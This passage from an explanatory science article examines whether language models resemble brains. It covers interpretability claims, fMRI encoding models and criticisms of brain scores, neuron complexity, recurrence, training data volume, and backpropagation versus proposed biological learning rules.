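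They then tested claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion adjustable numbers. A typical claim was that some set of at most two attention heads, the components of an attention layer, carries the answer to a certain kind of question. To test it, they swapped in the activity of those heads from another run and counted how often the model switched to the other run's answer. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and in 89 percent of cases the number of interventions was within the range they had predicted. Testing takes many more interventions when a set's success rate is close to the required one. If the claim requires a rate above 90 percent, a set that succeeds 90.5 percent of the time takes about a hundred times as many interventions as one that succeeds 95 percent of the time.

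This is much better than the worst case would suggest. But confirming that two heads are enough doesn't rule out another pair that would also be enough, and it doesn't explain what the heads do with the information.

### From information to organization

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the claims that researchers tend to run together. Each requires its own evidence:

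- The information is there. Someone can read it from the activity.
- It is used. Changing it changes what the system does.
- This is its role. Interventions favor one account of what the part does over rival accounts.
- This is the organization. Researchers know how the parts depend on one another to produce the behavior.

The chip example shows how easily people can assign a role to a part without enough evidence. The transistors that seemed tuned to brightness are evidence that the chip contains information about the screen, but not that it uses those transistors to set the brightness. Similarly, the chip needs the "Donkey Kong transistors" to run Donkey Kong, but that doesn't show what they do.

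Hu and colleagues trace the same steps through the history of research on face cells. Neuroscientists first found single neurons that fire strongly when an animal sees a face. Later work showed that groups of cells jointly carry information about what someone is seeing, so even cells that aren't selective may contribute. Neither finding established that the brain uses this information. Researchers can read the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorize the object.

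Neuroscientists then found that silencing and stimulating face cells altered how faces were perceived. This brought the research on face cells to the second step. To find out what the cells compute, researchers have to write an explicit model and design experiments that could refute it, as Chang and Tsao did in 2017. How later regions use the result to recognize a person is a further question, about organization.

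Researchers also found units in image-recognition networks that respond to particular objects, and some treated those units as the explanation of how the network recognizes the objects. Later work showed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. Interventions showed that some readable units affect what a network produces, which takes those units to the second step. As with face cells, a unit's effect on the output doesn't establish which operation it performs or how it works with other units.

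| Claim | Face cells | Object units in image networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The information is there | Yes | Yes |
| It is used | Yes, according to silencing and stimulation | Yes for some units |
| This is its role | Requires explicit models, which researchers have begun to test | Not established by selectivity or by an effect on the output |
| This is the organization | Largely open | Largely open for whole networks |

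Researchers don't have to take the steps in this order, and they may return to an earlier step after a later result. Hu and colleagues point out that the parts that carry out a procedure can change during training while the procedure stays much the same. In that case, even an accurate list of parts is the wrong kind of explanation.

Researchers have completed all four steps for the fly's compass and the network for modular addition. In both cases, they could write in one line what the system had to calculate, so they knew what its parts would have to contribute. Nobody can yet do that for recognizing a friend or understanding a sentence.

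## Predicting brain activity from language models

When a person and a language model process the same text, researchers can use the model's activations to predict part of the person's brain activity. This is the strongest evidence that the two systems are similar in some way other than both being unexplained. But some of the published predictions succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with language, and even when a prediction is sound, the model may work quite differently from the brain.

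### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a statistical model that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's activations. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, built such models for 112 people in five steps:

1. Each person lay in a scanner and listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, in nine parts of about ten minutes. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, and took an image every two seconds. The researchers averaged the signal within 416 regions of each brain.
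2. They ran the same text through versions of BERT and saved 768 activations per word from every layer.
3. Blood flow lags several seconds behind neural activity, so they spread each word's activations over the seconds that followed it, using a standard curve for the blood response.
4. For each region, they fitted a linear regression to eight of the nine parts of the story.
5. They used the regression to predict the signal in the ninth part, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and the recorded signal. They repeated this until every part had served as the test, then averaged the nine results.

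The regression in step 4 is a weighted sum of the activations a₁ to a₇₆₈:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₇₆₈a₇₆₈

The computer chooses the weights that minimize

sum of (y − ŷ)² + λ · (sum of w²)

where y is the recorded signal, ŷ is the prediction and λ sets a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, 768 adjustable weights could fit much of the random noise in the 2,500 or so images that each regression uses. The language model itself doesn't change during any of this.

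The correlation in step 5 is the brain score. A perfect prediction would score 1, and a useless one would score about 0. Many researchers then divide the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. Two recordings of the same person hearing the same sentence will differ because the person fidgets, their attention wanders and the scanner is noisy, and no model of language could predict those differences. Researchers estimate the ceiling from repeated recordings or from how well some people's recordings predict another person's.

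Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.30, and the ceiling is 0.40. The reported score is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The share of variation that a prediction accounts for is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 9 percent of the raw signal, not three quarters of the brain's activity. A perfect model would explain 16 percent, so this one explains 56 percent of what is predictable. The 0.75, 9 percent and 56 percent figures are all correct, and a headline could use any of them. The score also depends on the estimate of the ceiling. If the true ceiling is 0.50, the score should have been 0.60.

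Dividing by a noise ceiling is reasonable, because much of the variation in brain recordings is noise. *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment* (2025) pooled electrical recordings from eight people who had listened to the same 30-minute podcast. Keeping only the activity that the listeners shared substantially improved the language models' predictions.

The raw correlations are often tiny. When Yang and colleagues averaged theirs over large networks of brain regions, the highest was 0.038, which corresponds to about 0.14 percent of the variation. They had enough listeners to show that most of these correlations were reliably above zero, even though they were small.

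### The findings of 2021 and 2022

The most cited study in this field appeared in 2021. In it, Martin Schrimpf and coworkers compared 43 models on three sets of recordings, according to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). In the first set, ten people read short passages in a scanner. In the second, five people read single sentences while electrodes on the surface of their brains recorded electrical activity. In the third, five people listened to stories in a scanner.

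GPT2-XL, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word, had the best scores, and on one set of recordings it accounted for 100 percent of the variation that the ceiling allowed. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores. Schrimpf and his coworkers took these two results as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which the researchers took as a sign that the transformer's architecture might itself make a model's computations more like a brain's.

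Other groups found similar results in 2022. Ariel Goldstein and coworkers recorded brain activity with electrodes and found that GPT-2's activations predicted it at more sites than static word vectors did, though the static vectors also worked at many sites. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for each word, so "bank" gets the same list in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King confirmed the link between predicting words and predicting brain activity in much larger groups, with about 100 people for each of two recording methods. They described brains and language models as partially converging.

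*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) compared three types of network. Training made all three better at predicting brain activity, but how well a network predicted text was a poor guide to how well it predicted brain activity.

### Scores without any language

To score a model fairly, researchers must test it on recordings that are independent of those used to fit the regression. Schrimpf's team assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. This is a problem because brain signals drift slowly, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading.

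Suppose a brain region's responses to the four sentences of one passage are 5, 6, 5 and 6, and its responses to another passage are 1, 2, 1 and 2. A researcher hides the last response in each passage. A model whose only input is which passage a sentence belongs to can average the three visible responses and predict 5.3 and 1.3. These predictions are close to the hidden values, 6 and 2, although the model has no information about the words. The method fails if the researcher hides a whole passage, because there are then no responses from that passage to average.

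Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model of this kind, which assigns similar numbers to neighboring sentences and unrelated numbers to different passages. When they randomly divided sentences between the training and test sets, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL on the passages. In their later paper, Hadidi and colleagues found that it also accounted for over 80 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over half in the single sentences and nearly all in the stories. When they held out whole passages instead, the simpler model's score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero.

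How the data were split also changed which layers of the model best predicted brain activity. For the passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best with random splits, and its middle layers scored best when whole passages were held out. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* used the same recordings and reports that scores fell from about 0.35 to about 0.10 when whole passages were held out instead. Part of that drop may be legitimate, since responses to a new topic are harder to predict.

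Timing and length can raise a model's prediction score even with a proper train-test split. Brain signals often ramp up or down over the course of a passage, and they depend on how many words the person takes in per second. Any model whose activations reflect position or word count can predict those changes.

Sentence position and length explain why a model with random weights can predict brain activity. An untrained GPT2-XL gets a different code for each position in the text, so sentences in the same place in their passages have similar activations. Its units also turn most negative sums into something close to zero, which leaves a positive average. If the average is 0.2 per word, adding up the activations over a sentence gives 2 for ten words and 4 for twenty. The regression can therefore use the activations to estimate the sentence's position and length. Feghhi and colleagues found that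 these two features accounted for 98 to 100 percent of what the untrained model explained in the passages. So the untrained model's success gave no reason to think that the transformer's architecture is brain-like.

They then tested how much of the trained model's success came from simple features, adding one kind at a time. The passages came from two experiments. The table shows how much of the variation that GPT2-XL explained could also be explained by the simpler features.

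| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence position and length | 39% | 61% |
| The above plus static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| The above plus the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
| The above plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

GPT2-XL explained only about 3 percent of the raw variation in these recordings, and a small share of that required the model to combine words into sentences.

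Nastase (2025), the neuroscientist who reviewed the later paper before publication, called its criticism of the methods "unequivocally correct" in *Open reviews* but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. He checked several other studies, including those by Caucheteux and King and by his own collaborators, and found that most had held out continuous stretches of time or entire stories. Many since 2016 had also controlled for word rate. He pointed out that the three disputed sets of recordings are small and unusual, with short texts and few participants. The link between word prediction and brain scores disappears in these recordings, but Caucheteux and King found it in far more people.

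Hadidi and colleagues agree that many studies avoid these mistakes. In their own corrected analysis, models that take context into account still predicted brain activity better than static word vectors on all three sets of recordings, as older studies had found. Among these models, however, networks trained to predict the next word were no longer consistently better than networks that use the words on both sides, or than recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence.

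There is also evidence that a large collection of numbers is not enough by itself to produce high scores. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) ran the same scoring procedure on three transformers that resembled language models in architecture and training but had learned from other kinds of data. It concluded that the high scores are specific to models of human language. Together with the results on untrained models, this makes it likely that training on language puts something into a network that also matters in the brain, although identifying what that is will be harder.

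### Word meaning, context and surprise

Yang and colleagues tested three candidates on data from people who listened to *The Little Prince*. They held out entire parts of the story so that slow drift could not inflate the scores.

The first candidate is context. Unlike static word vectors, BERT adjusts its representation of each word to the surrounding sentence, but in all three languages the static vectors predicted brain activity as well as BERT or slightly better. Because the two systems also differ in their training and vocabulary, the researchers ran a cleaner test in the English listeners, comparing BERT's last layer with its own input codes, which don't yet depend on context. The last layer added predictive information in 46 of the 416 regions, and the input codes added none that the last layer lacked. Context therefore improves prediction in some regions, but word meaning alone accounts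 for most of the predictive power.

The test may underestimate how much context matters. The researchers gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and the story's sentences are simple enough for a child to follow. Someone listening to a detective novel would need far more of the earlier text to understand it.

The second candidate is prediction. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is:

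surprisal = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word. A word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. If brain scores were high because brains and models both predict words, the layers with the best predictions should also have the best brain scores. They didn't. Surprisal fell from layer to layer and dropped sharply at the last one, and the brain scores followed a different curve. The third candidate, how far each layer compresses its information, didn't match the brain scores either.

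This weakens the main conclusion of 2021, that brain scores are evidence that the brain predicts words, but it doesn't show that the brain makes no predictions. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth had proposed another explanation for the scores in 2024, that a network trained to predict words learns features of language that are useful for many purposes. A brain could use the same features to follow a story without predicting the next word.

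Yang and colleagues also tested whether the order of a model's layers matches the layout of the brain. Earlier studies had reported that early layers best predict regions closely tied to hearing and that deep layers best predict regions that handle meaning. In the new study, most pairs of layers scored about equally well in most regions, and the regions where a given layer did best differed by language. But the regions that the models could predict overlapped a great deal across English, Mandarin and French.

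### The order of processing

fMRI is too slow to follow the processing of a single word. In December 2025, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons many times a second. Three people had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and the researchers compared their recordings with 22 models.

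They predicted a model's activations from the brain signals, whereas most studies do the reverse. For nine layers of each model, they found how long after the start of a word this prediction was best. Early layers matched the brain best soon after the word began, and deeper layers did so later. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. The untrained models showed no such order and matched the brain very poorly.

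Two things strengthened the pattern:

| What the researchers varied | Smallest | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size, in models that were otherwise trained alike | 0.44, at 14 million weights | 0.96, at 12 billion weights |
| Context, in a single model | 0.19, with no preceding text | 0.93, with 1,000 words |

The two values on the left were too weak to distinguish from chance. The gains leveled off in the biggest models and slowed considerably after about 50 words of context. The order was about as clear for the least predictable quarter of the words as for the most predictable quarter.

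The correlation of 0.99 describes only the order of nine peaks. Layers that peak at 300, 310 and 320 milliseconds would get a perfect 1, and so would layers that peak at 300, 400 and 500. The correlation also doesn't measure what happens between peaks. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and language models share a computational path. The evidence fits that conclusion, but it also fits the weaker one that both go from words to context in the same order. Two systems with different procedures could do that, because any system that hears words one at a time has to identify a word before relating it to the rest of the story.

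The finding is compatible with the lack of a match between layers and regions in the three-language study. A region can take part in both early and late stages of processing, and a scanner that takes one image every two seconds would blur those stages together.

### Models trained to lose their brain scores

The studies so far compare a model with a brain without changing either. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (March 2026), Merlin and Toneva changed the model. They attached a small network to a language model and used it to predict fMRI recordings from the language model's activations. They then trained the language model to make those predictions worse, while ordinary training on text preserved its ability to predict words. The recordings came from eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who had read stories from a radio show.

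For comparison, they put other copies of the model through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order. This disrupted those copies to the same degree, but without targeting their match to real brain activity. They then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 sets of language problems, covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other skills. The models that had lost their brain scores did significantly worse overall, although both kinds predicted words about equally well.

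The result was clear for BERT and a small Llama model. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* and was inconsistent with the radio stories, where training had lowered the brain score less. The models also did worse in each of the five areas of language, but none of these differences was significant when averaged over all the experiments. In another test, models trained to predict the recordings better outperformed the scrambled-image models every time, though the original models still did better in some settings.

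Merlin and Toneva's experiment supports the claim that the information in a model that helps to predict brains also helps with language. This is narrower than their conclusion that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. If researchers trained a model to hide whether each word is a noun or a verb, it would probably do worse on grammar tests too, but that wouldn't show that it needed to resemble a list of nouns and verbs. The scrambled images rule out damage from the procedure itself, but the brain recordings may still have served as a rough index of ordinary linguistic information, which any competent language system needs. Researchers could test this by removing an equal amount of linguistic information that doesn't help to predict the brain and seeing whether the models' language performance drops less.

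### Stricter tests for likeness

In May 2026, Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set four conditions that a result must meet before it counts as alignment:

- The model's activations predict the brain better than simple features such as timing do, and better than deliberately spoiled versions of the model, for example with the words in shuffled order.
- The pattern of high and low scores across brain sites resembles the pattern found when one part of a brain predicts the others.
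- Removing one kind of information from the model, such as surprisal, harms the predictions where it should and not elsewhere.
- The result comes reasonably close to the agreement between one brain recording and another.

A result has to pass all four conditions. Jia applied them to six language models and three collections of electrical or magnetic brain recordings, and obtained 146 final verdicts. No result passed any of the conditions.

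To check that the test could be passed at all, Jia also ran it with brain recordings in place of the model. In one collection, recordings from one session passed the second condition when compared with those from another session. In another collection, recordings from different people failed it. The check therefore worked in one of the two collections where Jia could try it, but 134 of the 146 verdicts came from the remaining collection.

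A more serious limitation is that the models hardly predicted the brain, with only 35 of 414 raw scores above zero. Other researchers have obtained reliably positive scores from similar kinds of recordings, so the failure may partly reflect the available data and the choice of models, the largest of which had under two billion weights. Jia's results are better evidence about how many weak effects disappear under proper controls than about whether good predictions mean a model resembles the brain. For example, a spoiled version of the model matched or beat all 196 scores that had beaten the simple features.

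Vision research tests the second condition better, because its models predict brain activity well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* found that the pattern of similarity across visual regions varies very little from person to person, and that even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce it. Models with nearly the same score for a single region could differ sharply in how well they reproduced the whole pattern.

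### Why a good prediction can come from a different mechanism

All these experiments face a logical objection. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, spell out the reasoning that they find behind many published claims:

- If a model correlates with brain data, the model does what people do.
- This model correlates with brain data.
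- So this model does what people do.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false because different mechanisms can produce the same readings, as with the two sealed boxes. Guest and Martin give the example of a clockwork clock and a digital one that always show the same time. Researchers can reasonably assume the reverse of that premise, that a model which does what people do will correlate with brain data. Inferring the mechanism from the correlation is then a fallacy called affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

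They also noticed that researchers apply the first premise selectively. Image-recognition networks make mistakes that no person would, such as labeling a panda a gibbon after a change to the picture that people can't see. By the same logic, those mistakes should count against the networks as models of vision, but researchers usually conclude that the network needs adjustment.

The two XOR networks from earlier show how far a brain score can mislead. Suppose network B stands for the brain and network A for the language model. Network A counts the active inputs and network B compares them, so the two networks follow different procedures. A researcher records the activity of B's inner units and predicts it from the activity of A's.

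| x₁ | x₂ | A: h₁ − h₂ | B: h₁ | B: h₂ | B: h₁ + h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best linear prediction of B's first unit from A's units is (h₁ − h₂)/2, and its correlation with the true values is 0.58, which is higher than most brain scores. If the recording adds B's two units together, as a scanner combines the activity of many thousands of cells, the prediction is perfect. Two networks can therefore use different procedures and still give a brain score of 1, even when the recording has no noise.

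Vision researchers have found the same problem in practice. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* examines a method that compares which pictures two systems treat as similar. If every round object in a set of pictures is also smooth, and every angular one is rough, a system that sorts by shape and one that sorts by texture will treat exactly the same pictures as similar. In the paper's simulations, systems that classified objects in quite different ways still scored as highly similar.

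Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether fitting models to data can identify the model that generated the data. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. Then they used each model in turn to generate artificial judgments, fitted all 20 models to those, and checked whether the model that had generated them fit best. Sometimes another model fit better, because the regression step is flexible enough to allow it.

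Researchers who treat networks as models of the brain have a good reply to the charge of fallacy. Science seldom proceeds by strict deduction. A wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, but it is evidence of rain if few other things would have wet it. In numbers, a good brain score multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by

(chance of the score with a shared mechanism) / (chance of the score with different mechanisms)

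If these chances are 90 percent and 10 percent, the score raises a probability from 50 percent to 90 percent. If they are 90 and 80 percent, the probability rises only to 53 percent. Guest and Martin themselves accept inference to the best explanation, as long as researchers have several good explanations to choose from.

How much a brain score shows therefore depends on how easily a system with a different mechanism could get the same score. The experiments on confounds measure this with three systems that lack the mechanism GPT2-XL was supposed to share with the brain: a model given only the passage each sentence comes from, an untrained network, and a list of fixed word vectors. On some recordings, these systems reach much of GPT2-XL's score. There is still good evidence that brains and trained models contain overlapping information about words, because random networks and simple timing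 features do not fully account for the results. The evidence that they follow the same steps is weak. The timing results slightly favor that claim, and the lack of a match between layers and brain regions counts slightly against it.

### What a predictive network can explain

Guest and Martin call networks useful models and don't want neuroscientists to give up on them. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas, whom they quote, go further and hope to explain neural activity and behavior with biologically plausible models that can perform real tasks. Researchers can find out that a network is wrong because it predicts a number for every sentence at every moment, whereas a verbal theory that the brain "integrates context" may not predict any particular measurement.

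A neuroscientist who can't explain how a brain region responds to stories still can't explain it after discovering that layer 20 of a language model predicts its responses. She has a formula with hundreds of weights, and she doesn't understand its inputs either. In *Predicting the Brain Doesn't Mean Understanding It*, the cognitive neuroscientist Leyla Tarhan adds that a model with enough adjustable parts could fit almost any region. A neuroscientist who finds such a model does gain a system she can examine freely, but whether she learns anything about the brain from it depends on what she does with it.

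Researchers can learn about the brain by comparing how well two models that differ in a single respect predict its activity. In Tarhan's example, people watch videos of actions. If a network that processes both motion and form predicts their brain activity better than one that processes only form, motion probably matters to the brain too. Researchers can draw this conclusion without understanding either network. Comparing BERT's last layer with its input codes similarly shows that some brain regions carry information about a word's context. Such comparisons can show what information the brain has, but not how the brain uses it.

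Researchers can also use the model to choose new experiments. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and coworkers fitted an encoding model to people's brain responses to sentences, then used it to find new sentences that should strongly excite or quiet the brain's language regions. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose recordings weren't used to fit the model. This is a much harder test than predicting another part of the same story, because a model that relied on slow drift would fail it. The model passes the first test of understanding, prediction for new inputs, and could have practical uses, but it doesn't reveal the steps by which the brain processes a sentence.

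To identify the steps, researchers would have to examine the inside of the network, work out the procedure it uses, and look for a case in which a rival procedure predicts different brain activity. The choice of case matters because the XOR networks agree on all the ordinary inputs but differ when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.

Nobody has yet compared a language model with a human brain in a way that settles how people understand sentences, but interpretability research has begun to identify procedures in models that could be tested for in people. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first represented Texas internally, then answered "Austin". Neuroscientists could record from people with implanted electrodes, first to find out what activity usually accompanies thoughts of Texas, and then while they answer the same question. If people also think of Texas first,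 that activity should appear after they hear "Dallas" and before they say "Austin". If they have memorized the answer as a single fact, it may not appear. A positive result would show only that Texas came to mind, not that people used it to reach the answer, because the researchers couldn't replace it with California as was done in the model.

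## Comparing brains and language models directly

Neuroscience supplied the first designs for artificial networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as switches that are either on or off, and argued that networks of such switches could do simple calculations. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the weights of its connections. This resembled the psychologist Donald Hebb's earlier proposal that brains strengthen the pathways they use. Convolutional networks, which recognize images by detecting edges and then larger shapes, follow a simplified version of what Hubel and Wiesel found in the cat's visual cortex. Quanta Magazine's history of this work quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb calling McCulloch and Pitts's scheme "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. Designers stopped following biology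 with the transformer. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as surprisingly powerful and very unlike brains, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time.

Researchers can compare brains and language models point by point without a full theory of either, but only some differences are relevant to a given question. Debates about whether a language model understands a sentence as a person does are usually about the algorithmic level, meaning the steps each uses to understand it. A difference in material may not change those steps, just as the same program can run on two different chips.

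### One neuron and one unit

A neuron in the cortex does more than compute a weighted sum of its inputs, which is what a unit in a language model does. It receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, the branches that collect signals from other cells, and the effect of one input depends on activity elsewhere on the branch.

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints a 2021 study that measured how much more complicated a biological neuron is than an artificial one. Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London used a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. They sent random spikes to its synapses and trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the cell would fire. Then they looked for the smallest networks that passed a fixed accuracy threshold.

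| What the network had to imitate | What was enough |
| --- | --- |
| A textbook neuron that only adds up its inputs and leaks charge | One hidden unit |
| The pyramidal cell without its NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units |
| The complete pyramidal cell | Five to eight layers, for example seven layers with 128 channels each |

NMDA receptors, which are molecules at the synapse, account for most of the difference. They pass much more current when other inputs have already raised the voltage nearby, so two inputs close together on a branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

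The figure of five to eight layers depends on the threshold used, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the networks were already close to their best performance with four layers. The networks also imitated a simulated cell rather than a recorded one. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 estimate of two layers, but researchers at that time tried to match only a cell's average firing rate.

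The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers. Multiplying that by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives about 8 × 10¹⁷, or about 800,000 times the trillion connections that Hinton attributed to the largest chatbots. This product measures how many adjustable numbers it takes to copy one kind of device with the parts of another, not the size of the brain's program. A network would also need a great many units to predict how a coin bounces down a flight of stairs, even though the coin isn't computing anything.

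*Dendrites and Efficiency* reports that certain calcium channels let a dendrite respond most strongly to input that just reaches its threshold, and less to stronger input. If one active input is enough to reach the threshold, the dendrite responds to either input alone and much less to both together. This lets it compute XOR, which no single threshold unit can do. Arguments that compare the number of neurons with the number of units therefore fail, because they wrongly count a neuron as one unit. A network could still follow the same procedure as a brain, using several units where the brain uses one cell.

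### Loops and forward passes

In the brain, regions that handle the early stages of processing an image also receive signals back from later stages. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) note in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that such feedback and recurrence are known to play key roles in primate vision, and that most networks don't explicitly include them.

In each forward pass, a standard transformer sends activations from its first layer to its last and writes one token. It then starts again with that token added to the text. Later passes can use stored activations from earlier ones, but activations stored at one layer can affect only that layer and the layers after it. A result that first appears in the last layer can return to the first layer only through the token the model writes.

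Extra layers can replace some of the brain's loops. If a brain circuit repeats one operation four times, a network with four layers that each perform that operation gets the same result by the same steps. The difference becomes important when a task needs more steps than the network has layers. A model with 100 layers can do roughly 100 steps that depend on each other before it has to write something. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it gets about 100,000 steps, but only the words return to the first layer. This works well for algebra but should work badly when the intermediate results are hard to put into words, as in following one line through a tangle of others. Recurrence is therefore relevant to the dispute, at least for tasks of this sort.

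### Energy and words

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Quanta Magazine. One Nvidia H100, a chip that companies commonly use for language models, can draw 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. But the chip may use less energy for a task if it finishes sooner. If it writes a page in 10 seconds, it uses 7,000 joules, while a person who needs 10 minutes for the same page uses 12,000 joules in the brain alone. A large model needs several chips, which may serve many users at once, so either the brain or the model may use less energy per page. Including training makes the comparison harder, because researchers disagree about whether to count hundreds of millions of years of evolution as part of the brain's training.

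Energy use has no bearing on whether brains and language models work alike, since an old computer and a new one can run the same program using very different amounts of energy.

The amount of language is a different matter. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard 73 million by the age of ten. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9, on about 15 trillion tokens, and a token is about three quarters of an English word:

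(15 trillion × 0.75) / (20,000 × 365 × 10) ≈ 154,000

The model thus received about 150,000 times as many words as the child. The number of words children hear varies widely, but even if the figure for the child is ten times too low, the ratio would still be about 15,000.

Language models need part of the extra text to learn things that no ten-year-old knows, such as contract law and dozens of programming languages. The child also sees and touches the things people talk about, and gets answers when she asks questions. She starts with an advantage from evolution too, although the genome is so small that she is more likely to have inherited good ways of learning than a stock of facts.

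Even with these allowances, the ratio is good evidence that children and language models learn language differently, though it doesn't show that an adult and a trained model interpret a sentence by different steps. The ratio also affects what a test score means, because a model that answers a hard question correctly may have been trained on a very similar one, whereas a child is much less likely to have seen one before.

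### Backpropagation

Gradient descent depends on knowing how steeply the error changes with each weight. Backpropagation works out all these slopes in one pass, starting from the output and going backward. Hinton and two colleagues made it well known in 1986.

The smallest useful example has one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = w₁x and y = w₂h

If x is 1, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2, the output is 1. Suppose it should have been 2. The difference e is then −1, and the error to be reduced is e²/2. The computer calculates:

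- The slope for w₂, which is e · h = −0.5.
- The signal for the hidden unit, which is e · w₂ = −2.
- The slope for w₁, which is that signal times x, also −2.

With a step size of 0.1, w₂ rises to 2.05 and w₁ to 0.7, and the output improves to about 1.44. After more steps, w₂ settles near 2.14 and w₁ near 0.94, and the output is 2. In a larger network, a hidden unit adds up the signals from all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection.

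Neuroscientists have doubted since the beginning that neurons could do this. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) and *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) list much the same obstacles:

- To change w₁, the computer had to know w₂. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of a different synapse, and synapses generally carry signals in one direction. A return path would need exactly the same strengths as the forward path, and nobody has found such a match.
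- The change to one connection depends on activity everywhere downstream. In the cortex, the change in a synapse seems to depend on the two cells it joins, perhaps with a chemical signal that reaches many cells at once.
- The computer stores every activation on the way forward, then uses them on the way back. Brains aren't known to switch between two such phases.

### How brains might learn instead

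*Dendritic Localized Learning* (2025) reviews nine families of proposals and says there is no consensus on any of them. These are four of the main ones.

| Proposal | How a synapse learns which way to change | Evidence from brains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation | Activity varies at random, and a reward signal favors the variations that helped | Such chemical signals exist, but with many synapses this learning is very slow |
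| Feedback alignment | Error signals return through fixed, random connections | The cortex has many feedback connections, but nobody has shown that they carry errors in this way |
| Predictive coding | Each stage predicts the activity of the one before, and cells signal the mismatch | Expectations appear in early visual areas of mice, which other theories also allow |
| Dendritic learning | Feedback arrives on separate branches of the cell and tells it how to change | The most direct evidence so far, from the hippocampus and the cortex |

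Feedback alignment can work even when the feedback connection starts with the wrong sign. In the example above, suppose the signal returns to the hidden unit through a fixed connection of −0.7 instead of through w₂. The hidden unit now gets a signal with the wrong sign, so w₁ falls and the output gets worse. Once w₁ drops below zero, w₂ starts to fall too and eventually becomes negative. After 20 steps the output is 1.95. The feedback is now useful because w₂ has the same sign as the feedback connection. Feedback alignment removes the need for forward and feedback connections to have matching strengths, but it doesn't explain how a brain would calculate the error.

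The dendritic proposals start from the shape of pyramidal cells. The branches near the cell body mostly receive input from earlier stages of processing, while the distant branches receive input from other parts of the cortex. A cell could therefore keep the signal it is processing separate from the teaching signal. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* describes a network built on this plan, but the network still had to compare a phase before the teaching signal with one after it. The paper suggests how circuits in the cortex might avoid this comparison, but calls the suggestion speculative.

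Biologists have since found more evidence for the idea. According to *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, recent experiments showed that feedback from the cortex provides target signals for learning in the hippocampus, and that calcium spikes in the far dendrites produce this learning. The paper introduces a network in which each dendrite calculates its error locally by comparing the feedback with inhibition from neighboring cells. The network learned its tasks, which shows that the scheme can work but not that brains use it.

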